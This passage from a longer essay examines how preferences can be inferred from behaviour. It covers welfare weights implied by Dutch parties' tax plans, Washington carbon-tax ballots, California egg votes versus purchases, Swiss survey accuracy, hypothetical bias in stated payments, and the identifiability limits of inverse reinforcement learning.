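Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied the inverse-optimum method to plans for the 2002 election. They chose four parties that fit on a left-to-right scale: the Socialist Party (SP), the Labour Party (PvdA), the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the conservative-liberal VVD. Together these won 99 of the 150 seats. The study omits the second-largest party in the new parliament, Pim Fortuyn's anti-establishment populist party, which won 26 seats, because it had sent CPB no tax plan.

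### How a tax schedule implies weights

The method works from marginal tax rates. A worker's marginal rate is the share of an extra euro of earnings that goes in tax or in lost benefits. Suppose a government raises the rate on a narrow band of income. Everyone who earns more than the band pays a little more. Workers inside the band keep less of each extra euro, so they work less and the government loses some revenue. If the tax schedule was already the best one by the government's own values, the revenue left over must equal the harm to the people who pay, as the government weighs that harm. In a simplified form,

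(1 − G) × N = e × t/(1 − t) × z × n.

Here N is the number of workers who earn more than z, and G is the average weight on them. On the right, t is the marginal rate at z, n is the number of workers per euro of income around z, and e measures how strongly people respond to tax. At e = 0.25, a worker who keeps 1 per cent less of each extra euro earns 0.25 per cent less. A weight of 1 means the government values a euro held by that worker as much as a euro of revenue.

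In an example with 100 workers, 40 earn under 20,000 euros, 35 earn between 20,000 and 30,000, and 25 earn more. The marginal tax rate is one third at 20,000 euros and one half at 30,000. The government considers raising the rate by one percentage point on the 1,000 euros just above 20,000. The 60 workers above 20,000 would each pay 10 euros more, or 600 in total. Four of them earn an income within that band. They would keep 1.5 per cent less of each extra euro, so each would earn about 75 euros less and pay 25 euros less tax, costing the government 100 euros in total. The government would therefore gain 500 euros by taking 600 from the 60 workers. If it leaves the rate alone, the average weight it gives to a euro of theirs must be 500/600, or 0.83.

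At 30,000 euros the same change would take a total of 250 euros from the top 25 workers. Three workers are inside the band, and the government would lose 75 euros on each because their marginal rate is higher. It would gain a net 25 euros, so the weight on the top 25 is 0.10. The weights must average 1 across all workers, because giving every worker a euro costs the government a euro per worker, and the other two weights follow.

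| Income, euros | Workers | Implied weight | Implied weight if the rate at 20,000 were also one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 | 40 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 35 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Over 30,000 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the government appears to care more about the poor when it taxes low earners' extra euros more heavily, because everyone who earns more than 20,000 pays the rate on that band. A low rate there saves money for middle and high earners but does nothing for workers well below the band, who would gain more if the government collected the tax and gave them the proceeds.

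### What the four plans implied

Jacobs and colleagues used the earnings of 29,229 employees, projected to 2006, and CPB's estimates of how people respond to tax. Their full formula also accounts for whether people choose to work at all, but this hardly affects the results.

The weights implied by the existing tax system rise from the lowest earners to about a quarter of the way up the income distribution, stay level until the middle, at around 30,000 euros, and then fall steeply. People without jobs get only slightly more weight than the working poor. Marginal rates explain part of this pattern, because they climb towards 30,000 euros, where families lose rent and child subsidies as they earn more. The number of people who earn about that much explains more of it.

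All four parties' plans kept this pattern, giving the most weight to middle incomes, less to the poor, and almost none to the highest earners. As expected, SP and PvdA gave the poor relatively more weight and the rich less than CDA and VVD did.

Jacobs and colleagues call the higher weight on middle incomes "completely robust" across household types, but in their online appendix they report that the pattern is missing for second earners with children. The weights are also fairly flat for main earners, who tend to respond less to tax. The result does hold when they assume that everyone responds 50% less or 50% more strongly to tax.

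The weight on the rich is much less certain. For the highest earners the formula becomes

weight = 1 − (a × e − h) × t/(1 − t),

where a describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top (3.16 in the Netherlands) and h is how much people ease off as they get richer. With CPB's average figures, e is 0.25 and h is 0.05, and the weight reaches zero at a tax rate of about 57.5 per cent. That is the rate that raises the most revenue. At 58 per cent the weight is −0.02. If people respond half as strongly, it is about 0.5, and if they respond half as strongly again, about −0.5.

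In the main results, the weight at the top is slightly below zero, for the existing system and for the left's plans in particular. Taken literally, this means the parties would give up revenue to make the rich worse off. An earlier paper, *Optimal Redistributive Taxes and Redistributive Preferences in the Netherlands* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2013), found that the top rates maximised revenue, which implies a weight of zero. The difference between the two findings is too small to conclude that the parties resent the rich.

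### How similar the plans were

Jacobs and colleagues measured how far each party moved from the existing system by dividing the variance of its changes to the weights by the variance of the existing weights. They conclude that the parties "hardly deviate" from the status quo. But variance is in squared units, which makes small differences look smaller. The last column below gives the square root of this ratio, which compares the typical change in a weight with the typical spread of the weights.

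| Party | Seats won in 2002 | Ratio of variances | Ratio in ordinary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 9 | 13.6% | 37% |
| CDA | 43 | 5.1% | 23% |
| PvdA | 23 | 2.5% | 16% |
| VVD | 24 | 1.8% | 13% |

SP's change of more than a third is hard to describe as staying put, so the conclusion fits the other three parties better. Weights also change only slightly when policy changes, as they did with American aid. In the example of 100 workers, adding 3 percentage points to the marginal rate at 20,000 euros raises the weight on the poorest group only from 1.25 to 1.29. SP's plan to add 3 points to the rate in every tax bracket would have raised 8.2 billion euros a year, mostly to replace health-care premiums. Voters could reasonably have seen a large difference between parties even though their weights differed only slightly.

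The study also covers only taxes on earnings, with consumption and business taxes counted as if they fell on earnings. It leaves out taxes on capital and property, on which the parties differed in the expected order from left to right. The items in the appendix add up to 4.5 billion euros more from these taxes under SP's plan, about 1.2 billion more under PvdA's, 0.7 billion less under CDA's and 1.9 billion less under VVD's. Most of SP's increase came from a new capital gains tax. The charts of weights stop at 120,000 euros, so they also omit the kind of proposal SP is best known for, a 72 per cent tax bracket for incomes above 213,358 euros.

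This omission matters for any conclusion about the rich, because a government can take as much as possible from top salaries and still tax the wealthy lightly. *Inequality and Redistribution*, a study of Dutch national income, finds that the tax system as a whole is regressive, partly because it taxes capital income lightly.

### Comparing the plans with the speeches

Dutch politicians describe their differences in much starker terms. Mark Rutte, then the VVD prime minister, said in 2012 that socialists destroy wealth by letting the government take more than half of every euro people earn. The SP said in 2014 that right-wing policies make the rich richer and the poor poorer. These statements came a decade after the 2002 plans, so they are evidence of the parties' general outlook rather than of their promises at the time.

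Some of the proposed changes conflict with that rhetoric. SP proposed a tax credit of up to 1,017 euros for low-paid workers, to be withdrawn as earnings rose from about 21,400 to 28,000 euros. The withdrawal adds some 15 points to the marginal rate in that range, and it increased the weight on near-middle incomes relative to the working poor. CDA and VVD reduced the extra weight on middle incomes relative to the working poor. SP probably wanted to help low-paid workers and stopped the help at an income where it became expensive, rather than caring less about them than its opponents did.

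SP's child subsidy shows the same problem more clearly. The party would have ended the subsidy at 90,000 euros, and the weights jump and then drop around that income. Jacobs and colleagues say this suggests SP cares much more about families just below the line than about those just above it, but the party almost certainly chose 90,000 because it is a round number.

SP's recent writing is closer to the study's main finding. In *Klassenstrijd 2026* (2026), SP complains that the Dutch tax system stabilises inequality instead of correcting it. By the study's measure, SP's proposals in 2002 departed furthest from that system.

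### Why every party favoured the middle

The parties may have believed that work deserves support for its own sake. A party with that view would keep marginal rates low for low earners to encourage them to work more. The method would then understate how much the party cared about the poor, because it assumes that parties set tax rates only to move money between people.

Jacobs and colleagues think competition for votes is the best explanation. A large share of Dutch voters earn middle incomes, and in standard models of elections, parties court the voter in the middle. This is plausible for CDA and PvdA, which hoped to lead a government, but it explains less about SP, which held five seats before the election. Dutch parties win seats in proportion to their votes, so a small party can do well without winning over the middle. Because the plans reflect tactics as well as values, Jacobs and colleagues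 call their results "political weights" rather than the usual "social welfare weights".

Parties' attachment to the existing system explains more of the evidence. They write their plans as lists of changes to current law, so anything they leave alone keeps the weights it already had. They also have reason to avoid radical proposals because they expect to negotiate with one another after the election, and groups that benefit from current rules resist losing them. If so, the high weight on middle incomes comes largely from decades of earlier decisions. A party's proposed changes would then be better evidence of what it wanted than the level of its weights, much as Edo State's budget cut was better evidence than its health share in any one year.

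The parties may also have had a different model of how people respond to tax. If left-wing politicians believed that high earners barely respond, they could raise the top rate and sincerely expect more revenue. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016), an earlier version of the study, points to CPB's revenue estimates, which assumed that nobody would change their behaviour in response to a tax change. A party that set the top rate too high therefore still got credit for the full revenue. This explains weights below zero better than hostility to the rich does.

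Mistaken beliefs about high earners cannot explain the pattern at lower incomes, which persists whether people respond strongly or weakly to taxes. Confusion about marginal tax rates might explain it. Jacobs and colleagues concede that politicians may not understand the difference between marginal and average rates, in which case the weights would not reveal what politicians want. The second column of weights in the example shows how easily this could happen, since few politicians would think of a higher tax on low earners' extra euros as a way to help the poor.

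### Earlier studies and the American weights

Economists had been inferring governments' preferences for decades before the Dutch study. In 1968 Burton Weisbrod looked for weights on different groups that would explain the US government's choice of public projects. In papers from 1975 and 1976, Daniel McFadden asked what objectives would explain the routes California's highway officials chose for new freeways. In 1978 Vidar Christiansen and Eilev Jansen applied the idea to Norway's taxes on goods.

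Detailed data on individual incomes and tax rates later let researchers infer these weights from a whole income tax. François Bourguignon and Amadeo Spadaro did this for France in a 2012 paper and, like the Dutch study, found low weights on the working poor and negative weights on the highest earners. The 2025 studies of PROGRESA and of tariffs belong to the same line of work.

Unlike the Dutch weights, American weights fall steadily as income rises, except at the very top, even though American marginal rates also rise with income. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the contrast to the larger Dutch middle class. In the example of 100 workers, if two people instead of three had incomes in the band just above 30,000 euros, while every tax rate and the size of each group stayed the same, the weight on the middle group would fall from 1.36 to 1.14, below the 1.25 on the poorest. Two governments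 with identical tax rates can therefore appear to have opposite priorities because their citizens' incomes are distributed differently.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, calculates that a dollar of benefit to poor Americans should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to rich ones. He does not need to assume that any policymaker holds those values. If a project gives the poor a dollar, the government can make the tax system slightly less progressive, leaving the poor where they started and the rich $1.50 to $2 better off. The weights are the rates at which the tax system converts one group's money into another's, although they depend on the tax schedule in force.

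Hendren uses them to compare economies. He finds that American growth, adjusted for rising inequality, is 15 to 20 per cent lower than GDP growth. He also finds that the United States could not reproduce the Dutch distribution of income through its tax system, despite having a higher income per head, because its incomes before tax are much more unequal.

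## How citizens answer, vote and buy

Someone who votes for a Dutch party accepts its whole programme, so her vote shows little about what she thinks of any one tax. In Switzerland and many American states, citizens also vote directly on single policies. Researchers can compare those votes with what the same public told pollsters and, for some goods, with what it bought.

### Two carbon taxes in Washington State

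Washington was the first American state to hold a popular vote on a carbon tax, as the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy (2019) notes in a research digest. The 2016 proposal would have charged 25 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide from its second year, about 22 cents on a gallon of petrol, and returned the money by cutting other taxes. It lost, with 41 per cent in favour. In 2018 campaigners tried a lower charge, starting at 15 dollars a tonne, and promised to spend the revenue on clean energy and other green projects. That lost too, with 43 per cent in favour.

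Opinion surveys had found majority support for a carbon tax. In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) conclude from the two defeats that such surveys can be misleading. (Arthur Pigou was an economist who proposed taxing activities that harm others.) Their 2019 working paper estimated that the campaigns had cut support by 20 percentage points. By that estimate, 61 and 63 per cent would have voted yes without the campaigns, so the surveys may have accurately measured opinion before people argued over a real proposal. The abstract of the published article omits the estimate, which is a reason for some caution.

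Whether Washingtonians' votes or their survey answers are better evidence of what they valued depends on what they learned from the campaigns. A voter who learned that the tax would raise her fuel bill was better informed than when she answered a survey, much like Americans who learn how little of the budget goes to foreign aid. But campaigns also persuade, and in 2018 the opponents, funded mostly by oil companies, spent over $30 million, about twice as much as the supporters.

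Anderson and colleagues find that the prospect of higher energy costs partly explains why the average voter opposed the tax. They also measured the ideology of each precinct, a small voting district, by how its residents voted on other initiatives, and found that ideology explains 90 per cent of the variation in the carbon tax vote across precincts. These findings are compatible. If worry about fuel bills lowered support by ten points in every precinct, the tax could lose without any change in how the precincts ranked. The 90 per cent figure also applies to precincts rather than individuals, whose differences mostly disappear when hundreds of votes are averaged. Still, if votes on unrelated questions predict the carbon tax vote this well, many of the no votes probably reflected attitudes to taxes and government in general rather than a judgement about the climate.

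How the money would be used also mattered. Conservatives preferred the 2016 version, which cut other taxes, and liberals preferred the 2018 version, which paid for green projects. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters would accept any carbon tax, 13 per cent only one that cuts other taxes, and another 13 per cent only one that funds green projects. A pollster who asks about "a carbon tax" without saying where the money goes could accurately report 56 per cent in favour, yet either version would get 43 per cent at the ballot. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that enough real voters set such conditions to produce this result. But the example shows that a majority can favour the general idea while every actual proposal loses, without anyone lying or changing their mind.

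Anderson and colleagues forecast that no other state is liberal enough to pass either of Washington's policies. In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a law that also puts a price on carbon, by capping emissions and making large polluters buy permits. In November 2024, 62 per cent of voters rejected an initiative to repeal it. Opinion may have shifted in six years, or voters may have become attached to programmes already funded by permit sales. Either way, it would have been wrong to conclude from the first two ballots that Washingtonians would not accept a carbon price.

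### Banning the eggs that most people buy

In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens more space than the usual cages allowed. According to Malone (2016), 63.5 per cent voted yes, although cage-free and organic eggs together had made up less than 10 per cent of the state's egg sales. Bovay and Sumner (2013) report that specialty eggs made up only 3.8 per cent of the national market in January 2010, more than a year after the vote.

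Massachusetts followed in 2016, when 78 per cent of voters backed a ban on selling eggs from closely confined hens. In 2018, 63 per cent of Californians voted for Proposition 12, which added a ban on sales to the state's existing rules. The NC State Economist (2022) contrasts that vote with retail data in which cage-free eggs were 14 per cent of the eggs Californians consumed.

Voting and buying are both actions, so the usual advice to judge people by what they do, not what they say, gives no single answer here. Californians seemed to care little about hens when they shopped but a good deal when they voted. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk reports that a colleague called the 2008 result an "unfunded mandate" because voters made farmers adopt costlier methods that shoppers had declined to pay for.

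The Californian figures make it hard to believe the egg industry's theory that voters and shoppers were different people, with animal lovers more likely to turn out. Roughly three in five eligible Californians voted in 2008, so yes voters on Proposition 2 were more than a third of eligible adults. Even if they included every buyer of cage-free eggs, most of them must have been buying ordinary eggs or none, and WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* cites industry research that 94 per cent of American households buy eggs.

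Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, tested the theory directly with real food and real money. Participants chose between snacks, some of which contained eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban the snacks with caged eggs. Some people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted for the ban in the same session, so differences between the people who buy and the people who vote cannot fully explain the gap. *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, an Oklahoma State University thesis that describes the same design, claims this as the first laboratory replication of the gap.

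The experiment was less successful at finding the cause. The researchers varied the procedure to test several other explanations. The thesis reports no strong support for any of them, but the published article reports some support for two. One is that shoppers wrongly believe they already buy cage-free eggs, and the other is a bandwagon effect, in which people side with what they think is the popular view.

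### One hen or forty million

Price cannot be the whole explanation, because the ban also made eggs more expensive. Bovay and Sumner report that before the ban, cage-free eggs cost about a dollar more per dozen than conventional eggs, a premium of 56 per cent. A Californian consumes about 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, so switching would have cost about 25 dollars a year. Malone estimates that after Proposition 2 took effect in 2015, Californians paid between 48 cents and 1.08 dollars more per dozen, or between 12 and 27 dollars a year each. The ban may have cost them somewhat less than switching would have, but the amounts are similar.

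The benefits differ far more. A laying hen produces very roughly 300 eggs a year, so one Californian's purchases keep about one hen in a cage, and the purchases of all 40 million Californians keep about 40 million. Let v be the amount, in dollars a year, that a Californian would give to have one hen out of a cage. If both the switch and the ban cost her 25 dollars, then she

buys cage-free eggs if v > 25, and

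votes for the ban if 40,000,000 × v > 25.

The second condition holds for any v above a ten-thousandth of a cent. A person anywhere between that and 25 dollars will buy caged eggs and vote to ban them, with a single, stable set of values. Free-riding among aid donors has the same structure. On this account, neither record is wrong. The purchase shows that v is below 25 dollars, the vote shows that it is above almost nothing, and nearly all of the interesting range lies between the two. (Someone who minded only her own part in caging hens would do the reverse, buying cage-free eggs and caring little about the ban.)

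This account doesn't fully explain why the gap also appeared in the laboratory. A ban there could affect only the snacks on offer, so binding everyone else had a tiny benefit compared with a statewide law. Scale probably explains a large part of the Californian result, but the gap must have another cause as well.

Another possible explanation is that a single vote rarely decides anything. If the chance of breaking a tie is one in a million, the expected cost of voting yes is a millionth of 25 dollars, far less than a cent. A voter who would refuse to pay the 25 dollars if the decision were hers alone might still vote yes for the small satisfaction of taking the hens' side. Economists call this expressive voting. Such a vote is more like a survey answer than a purchase, because it costs the voter almost nothing.

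Washington's carbon tax is a partial test of this idea. Each voter there had just as little chance of deciding the result, so a yes vote was just as unlikely to raise their own bills, but voters still rejected the tax, partly because of energy costs. People therefore seem to consider the price when they vote, even when their own vote hardly affects whether they pay it. The price was also higher than for eggs. A driver who uses 500 gallons of petrol a year would have paid about 110 dollars more under the 2016 proposal, before any tax cuts. The test is only partial because voters can also express an ideology, and a conservative who enjoys opposing a new tax votes the same way as one who has calculated what it would add to her fuel bill.

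Voters may have expected farmers to bear the cost of the egg rules. That was plausible in 2008, because Proposition 2 covered only farms in California and shops could still sell caged eggs from other states. The legislature closed that gap two years later. By 2018 Californians had paid higher egg prices for more than three years, and the new measure explicitly restricted what shops could sell, yet support fell by less than a percentage point. Many voters may never have connected the price with the law, but if support had depended on voters not knowing the cost, it would probably have fallen further.

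There is better evidence for ignorance about farming as an explanation. Lusk (2010), in *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California*, used shop scanner data from San Francisco and Oakland and found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose in the months before the first vote, in response to newspaper articles about the proposition. Some shoppers had evidently not been thinking about cages when they bought eggs, and changed what they bought once they did. *Do consumers really know what cage free is and what it entails?*, published in Choices, raises the related possibility that shoppers misunderstand what the production systems involve. But cage-free eggs remained a small minority of purchases after a statewide campaign about cages, so information can have closed only a little of the gap.

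### Citizens and consumers

The American philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people who vote one way and buy another are answering different questions. A person buys as a consumer, pursuing what she wants for herself and her family, but votes as a citizen, judging what her community ought to do. Sagoff asked his students about a ski resort that Disney had wanted to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy visiting such a resort and few planned to visit the wilderness, yet nearly all thought the resort should not be built. Sagoff did not think the students were confused. The judgement that the valley should stay wild is a claim that others can dispute with reasons, so he thought it was a mistake to treat it as a desire and ask how much a student would pay to satisfy it.

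If Sagoff is right, an economist can't infer Californians' views on hen welfare from their shopping. Their votes would be the only evidence on what the state should do, however few cage-free eggs they bought.

Economists can reply that the arithmetic in the hens example explains the same behaviour without a second self. Staying away from a resort that already exists protects no wilderness, so a student who cares about the valley and also likes skiing would oppose the resort but use it once it was built. On this view, people have one set of preferences, covering both their own consumption and the state of the world, but when they shop they can act effectively only on those about their own consumption. Sagoff's students would be no more divided than a driver who wants everyone to obey a speed limit but does not slow down alone.

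The reply shows that the votes can be explained without two roles, but not that people never switch between them. The laboratory result could still fit Sagoff's distinction, since a person who thinks "what should we allow?" when she votes could vote to ban a snack she had chosen minutes earlier, even if the ban would spare hardly any hens. His distinction explains the carbon tax vote less well. People were acting as citizens both when they told pollsters they favoured a tax and when they voted it down, yet concern about their own energy bills, which Sagoff would assign to the consumer, still influenced the vote.

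### Survey answers and secret ballots in Switzerland

Surveys of voting behaviour are easiest to check in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national policies several times a year. In the two or three weeks after each national vote, pollsters telephoned about 1,000 eligible voters and asked how they had voted. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk, 2015) compares their answers with the official results of 184 votes between 1987 and 2007. People were describing a decision they had already made, so a change of mind cannot explain any difference. The remaining possible explanations are that some people misreported their vote and that people who answer surveys vote differently from those who don't.

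The surveys missed the true share of yes votes by 4.7 points on average. Part of that error is due to chance, since about 550 respondents in a typical survey, somewhat more than half, said they had voted, and random sampling alone produces an average error of a little under 2 points in a group that size. Funk found statistically significant errors, at the usual 5 per cent level, for 60 of the 184 votes, compared with the nine or so expected by chance.

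The error depended heavily on the subject. Surveys overstated support by 12 points for proposals to make immigration easier, 6.7 points for gender equality and 3.6 points for protecting the environment. They understated support for restricting immigration by 5.1 points. The largest error was on a proposal to improve conditions for working mothers, which 55 per cent of voters supported but 72 per cent of respondents said they had supported. Funk found no significant error on health, the retirement age, direct democracy or the federal finances.

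Respondents seem to have hidden views they thought would sound bad. Compared with the actual results, proposals that the main left-wing party supported did 4.9 points better in the surveys than proposals it opposed. Most of this difference remained after Funk adjusted the samples for age, religion, education and declared party. The difference was concentrated in votes that respondents considered important. A skewed sample is unlikely to explain that pattern, because the same people answered about important and minor proposals that were voted on the same day, but the estimate for same-day votes is imprecise. Some people also claimed to have backed the winning side when they hadn't.

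These errors are small next to the 20-point fall in Washington. Even if Americans overstate their support for the environment as much as the Swiss do, that would account for only about 4 of the 20 points. The rest would have to come from the campaigns and from the difference between a general idea and an actual proposal. On most subjects, a survey is a fairly good record of choices people have already made under real conditions.

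Until 2003, some Swiss towns decided by secret ballot whether to give citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, years in the country, language skills and integration. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) recreated these decisions as hypothetical choices in 2014, with invented applicants and 1,979 citizens from the same towns. In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

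The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of five formats. In the most accurate, respondents saw two applicants side by side in a table and decided on each. Its estimates of 21 effects, such as that of being Turkish or having a degree, differed from those in the real votes by 2 points on average and by 9 at most. This is impressive for a survey held more than ten years later on a subject where people have reason to hide their views. The format most like the real leaflets, a paragraph about a single applicant, was much less accurate and showed no clear penalty for any origin.

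Hainmueller and colleagues think the side-by-side format made people pay attention. With single paragraphs, 72 per cent of respondents accepted all ten applicants they saw, compared with 56 per cent with paired tables. Respondents who accept everyone add nothing to the measured penalty against Turkish applicants. For the overall penalty to reach 17 percentage points with single paragraphs, the other 28 per cent would have to reject Turkish applicants about 60 percentage points more often than Dutch ones.

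Even the best format, which accurately showed what counted against an applicant, badly underestimated how often voters said no. It predicted that they would reject about 21 per cent of the actual applicants, but they had rejected 37 per cent. Well-designed questions also have to go to the right people. When the researchers ran one format on students and staff at a university in Zurich, the respondents did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav origin at all.

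### Stated and actual payments

What people say they would pay is also an unreliable guide to how much they pay when they have to. The gap between the two is called hypothetical bias. In a meta-analysis of studies that measured both, Kanya et al. (2019) put the pooled ratio of stated to actual payment at 1.79, with an interval from 1.56 to 2.04. On that ratio, somebody who says she would pay 100 dollars would pay about 56. A few extreme results raised the simple average across studies to 3.2. Individual ratios ran from 0.7, where people paid more than they had said, to 11.8.

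For ordinary consumer goods the gap is smaller. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21 per cent. They also found that asking people for a figure was more accurate than indirect methods, in which people choose between products at different prices. Marketing researchers had generally assumed the opposite. This finding conflicts less with the Swiss citizenship study than it seems to, because Schmidt and Bijmolt tested the level of payment, and the Swiss choice experiments also got levels wrong.

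Exaggeration would not distort the ranking of priorities if people overstated every good by the same factor, but the different ratios make that unsafe to assume. Suppose a respondent says she would pay 179 dollars towards a clinic and 121 dollars for a coat. If the pooled ratio applies to the clinic and the consumer ratio to the coat, she would really pay 100 dollars for each. Her answers would make the clinic look about one and a half times as valuable as the coat, although she values them equally. Atozou et al. (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, therefore let the causes of the bias differ between private and public goods.

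Survey designers can reduce the bias. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* describes a meta-analysis by the economists Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu, which found that stressing to respondents that their honest answers mattered cut the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95 per cent. Pollsters can hardly use this method for most questions about national policy, because a respondent's answer usually won't change a policy such as the carbon tax.

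Researchers still cannot say in advance how well a given survey will predict behaviour. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, note that studies comparing answers about invented situations with observed actions reach very different results, and they propose that social norms and the burden of acting explain the variation. Both would make an early poll on a carbon tax overstate support, since saying yes sounds responsible and imposes no burden. A Swiss voter reporting how she voted on the retirement age faces no such pressure and no burden she hasn't already accepted, and surveys on that vote were about right.

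## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover from behaviour

A vote or a purchase can be studied as a single choice, but a government's decisions change the ones it faces later. If it pays for vaccinations this year, fewer people will need treatment next year. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, deals with such linked decisions. Theorists of IRL have also worked out which facts about an agent's goals cannot be inferred from any amount of behaviour.

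### From rewards to behaviour and back

Suppose a donor government decides each year whether to fund a clinic in a poor region. The region's population has two possible *states*, healthy or ill. The donor has two *actions*, to fund or not to fund, and its action affects next year's state. A *reward function* gives a number to each combination of state and action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The donor's *policy* is its rule for what to do in each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that economists use "policy" for taxes and laws. "Decision rule" is therefore clearer here.

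The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what it leads to:

Q(state, action) = reward + γ × expected value of the next state.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and searches for the decision rule that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from observed behaviour. The researcher proposes a reward function, calculates how an agent with that reward would behave, and adjusts the proposal until the calculated behaviour matches the observed behaviour.

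Inferred rewards are useful for predicting choices when conditions change. If conditions stayed the same, a researcher could predict next year's choice by copying the observed pattern. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so researchers can't tell from past sales what drivers would do under a much lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate a lower tax. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol left most Danes better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions.

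Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reports that a large set of reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that every decision rule is optimal under that reward, so any aid budget would be consistent with a donor that cared about nothing.

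Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives an answer, but real agents may not have such clear-cut preferences. The method could make a donor that slightly preferred not to fund the clinic look strongly opposed to it.

### Turning behaviour into probabilities

From 2008, researchers increasingly used the noisy choice rule instead, with Q as the value of each action. Under this rule, a reward of zero no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts that the donor will fund the clinic in about half the years.

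The rule also lets a researcher compare two candidate rewards. Suppose funding is better than not funding by 1 under the first candidate and worse by 1 under the second, both seem equally likely at the start, and β = 1. Each year without funding then multiplies the odds on the second candidate by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. If the choices are independent, the odds after three such years are about 20 to 1. If the donor funds the clinic in the fourth year, the odds fall to about 7 to 1.

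Economists studying dynamic discrete choice arrived at the same formula independently, but they explain the noise differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the agent always takes the best action but knows things the observer doesn't, so its choices only look random. Random-looking variation in a government's budgets could therefore reflect confidential information, as well as carelessness or a taste for variety.

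Revealed preference theory assumes less about noise and recovers less. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that Afriat's theorem first tests whether an agent maximises anything, while classical IRL assumes that it does. If the agent passes, the theorem gives a set of utility functions that fit its choices. Any increasing transformation of one of them also fits, so the data rank the options without showing how much better one is than another. The noisy choice rule gives strengths of preference only because it assumes that agents choose more consistently when the difference in value is bigger. In revealed preference theory, the counterpart of the zero reward is a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles.

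### Wanting to give or wanting the result

Even if the noisy choice rule is exactly right, a donor's choices may not show whether it values funding a clinic or the health that results. Suppose that people are healthy in the year after the clinic is funded and ill otherwise, and that γ = 0.9. Donor A gets a reward of 1 in every year in which it funds the clinic, whatever happens to the patients. Donor B gets no reward from funding itself, but gets 1.11 in every year in which people are healthy. Funding this year is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.11 to donor B, which is also 1. At β = 1, both donors fund the clinic in 73 per cent of years, and even an endless record of their choices would not distinguish them.

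The general result is that the reward must have the form

reward(s, a) = (1/β) × log P(a in s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state),

where v can be any set of numbers, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this freedom remains however rich the data are. It is a fact about the model, so a better algorithm won't remove it.

Observing the two donors in different circumstances can tell them apart. Suppose a war starts, and a funded clinic now keeps people healthy only half the time. Donor A still gains 1 from funding the clinic and still funds it in 73 per cent of years. Donor B now gains only 0.5, so it funds the clinic in 62 per cent of years.

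Rolland and colleagues worked out in 2022 when this approach succeeds. They consider two agents who have the same reward but whose actions have different consequences, or who discount the future differently. With n states, each agent's record leaves n numbers undetermined, so there are 2n unknowns. Both records must imply the same reward for every action in every state, which gives one equation for each pair of state and action. The reward can be recovered, up to adding a constant, exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. The clinic example has two states and two actions, which gives four unknowns and four equations. Three of the equations are independent, so the reward can be recovered up to a constant.

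They also prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes over time regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. This limit matters less for questions about priorities. A donor may enjoy years when the world economy booms, and its choices will never show how much, but that enjoyment does not affect whether it prefers aid to defence.

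### Comparisons that could separate motives

To use this result, an observer needs cases in which values stayed the same while the consequences of acting changed in a known way. A comparison of Norway and the United States can't assume shared values, because whether they share them is the question. Britain had different governments in 2013 and 2025, so the values behind its decisions may have changed. Nigeria's five recent budgets may reflect stable values, but they were made in similar circumstances, so they add little information.

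The study of the UN Security Council comes closest to meeting the condition. It compares American aid to the same poor country before, during and after the country's two years on the council. The main change between these periods was how much influence a dollar of aid could buy. Aid rose during the term and fell back afterwards, as we would expect if influence is part of the donor's reward.

The other donors' response to the American cuts of 2025 is a weaker case. Most of their governments stayed in office, and each dollar they gave mattered more because the largest donor had stopped giving. But their fear of Russia may also have changed that year, in which case their rewards for helping Ukraine did not stay constant.

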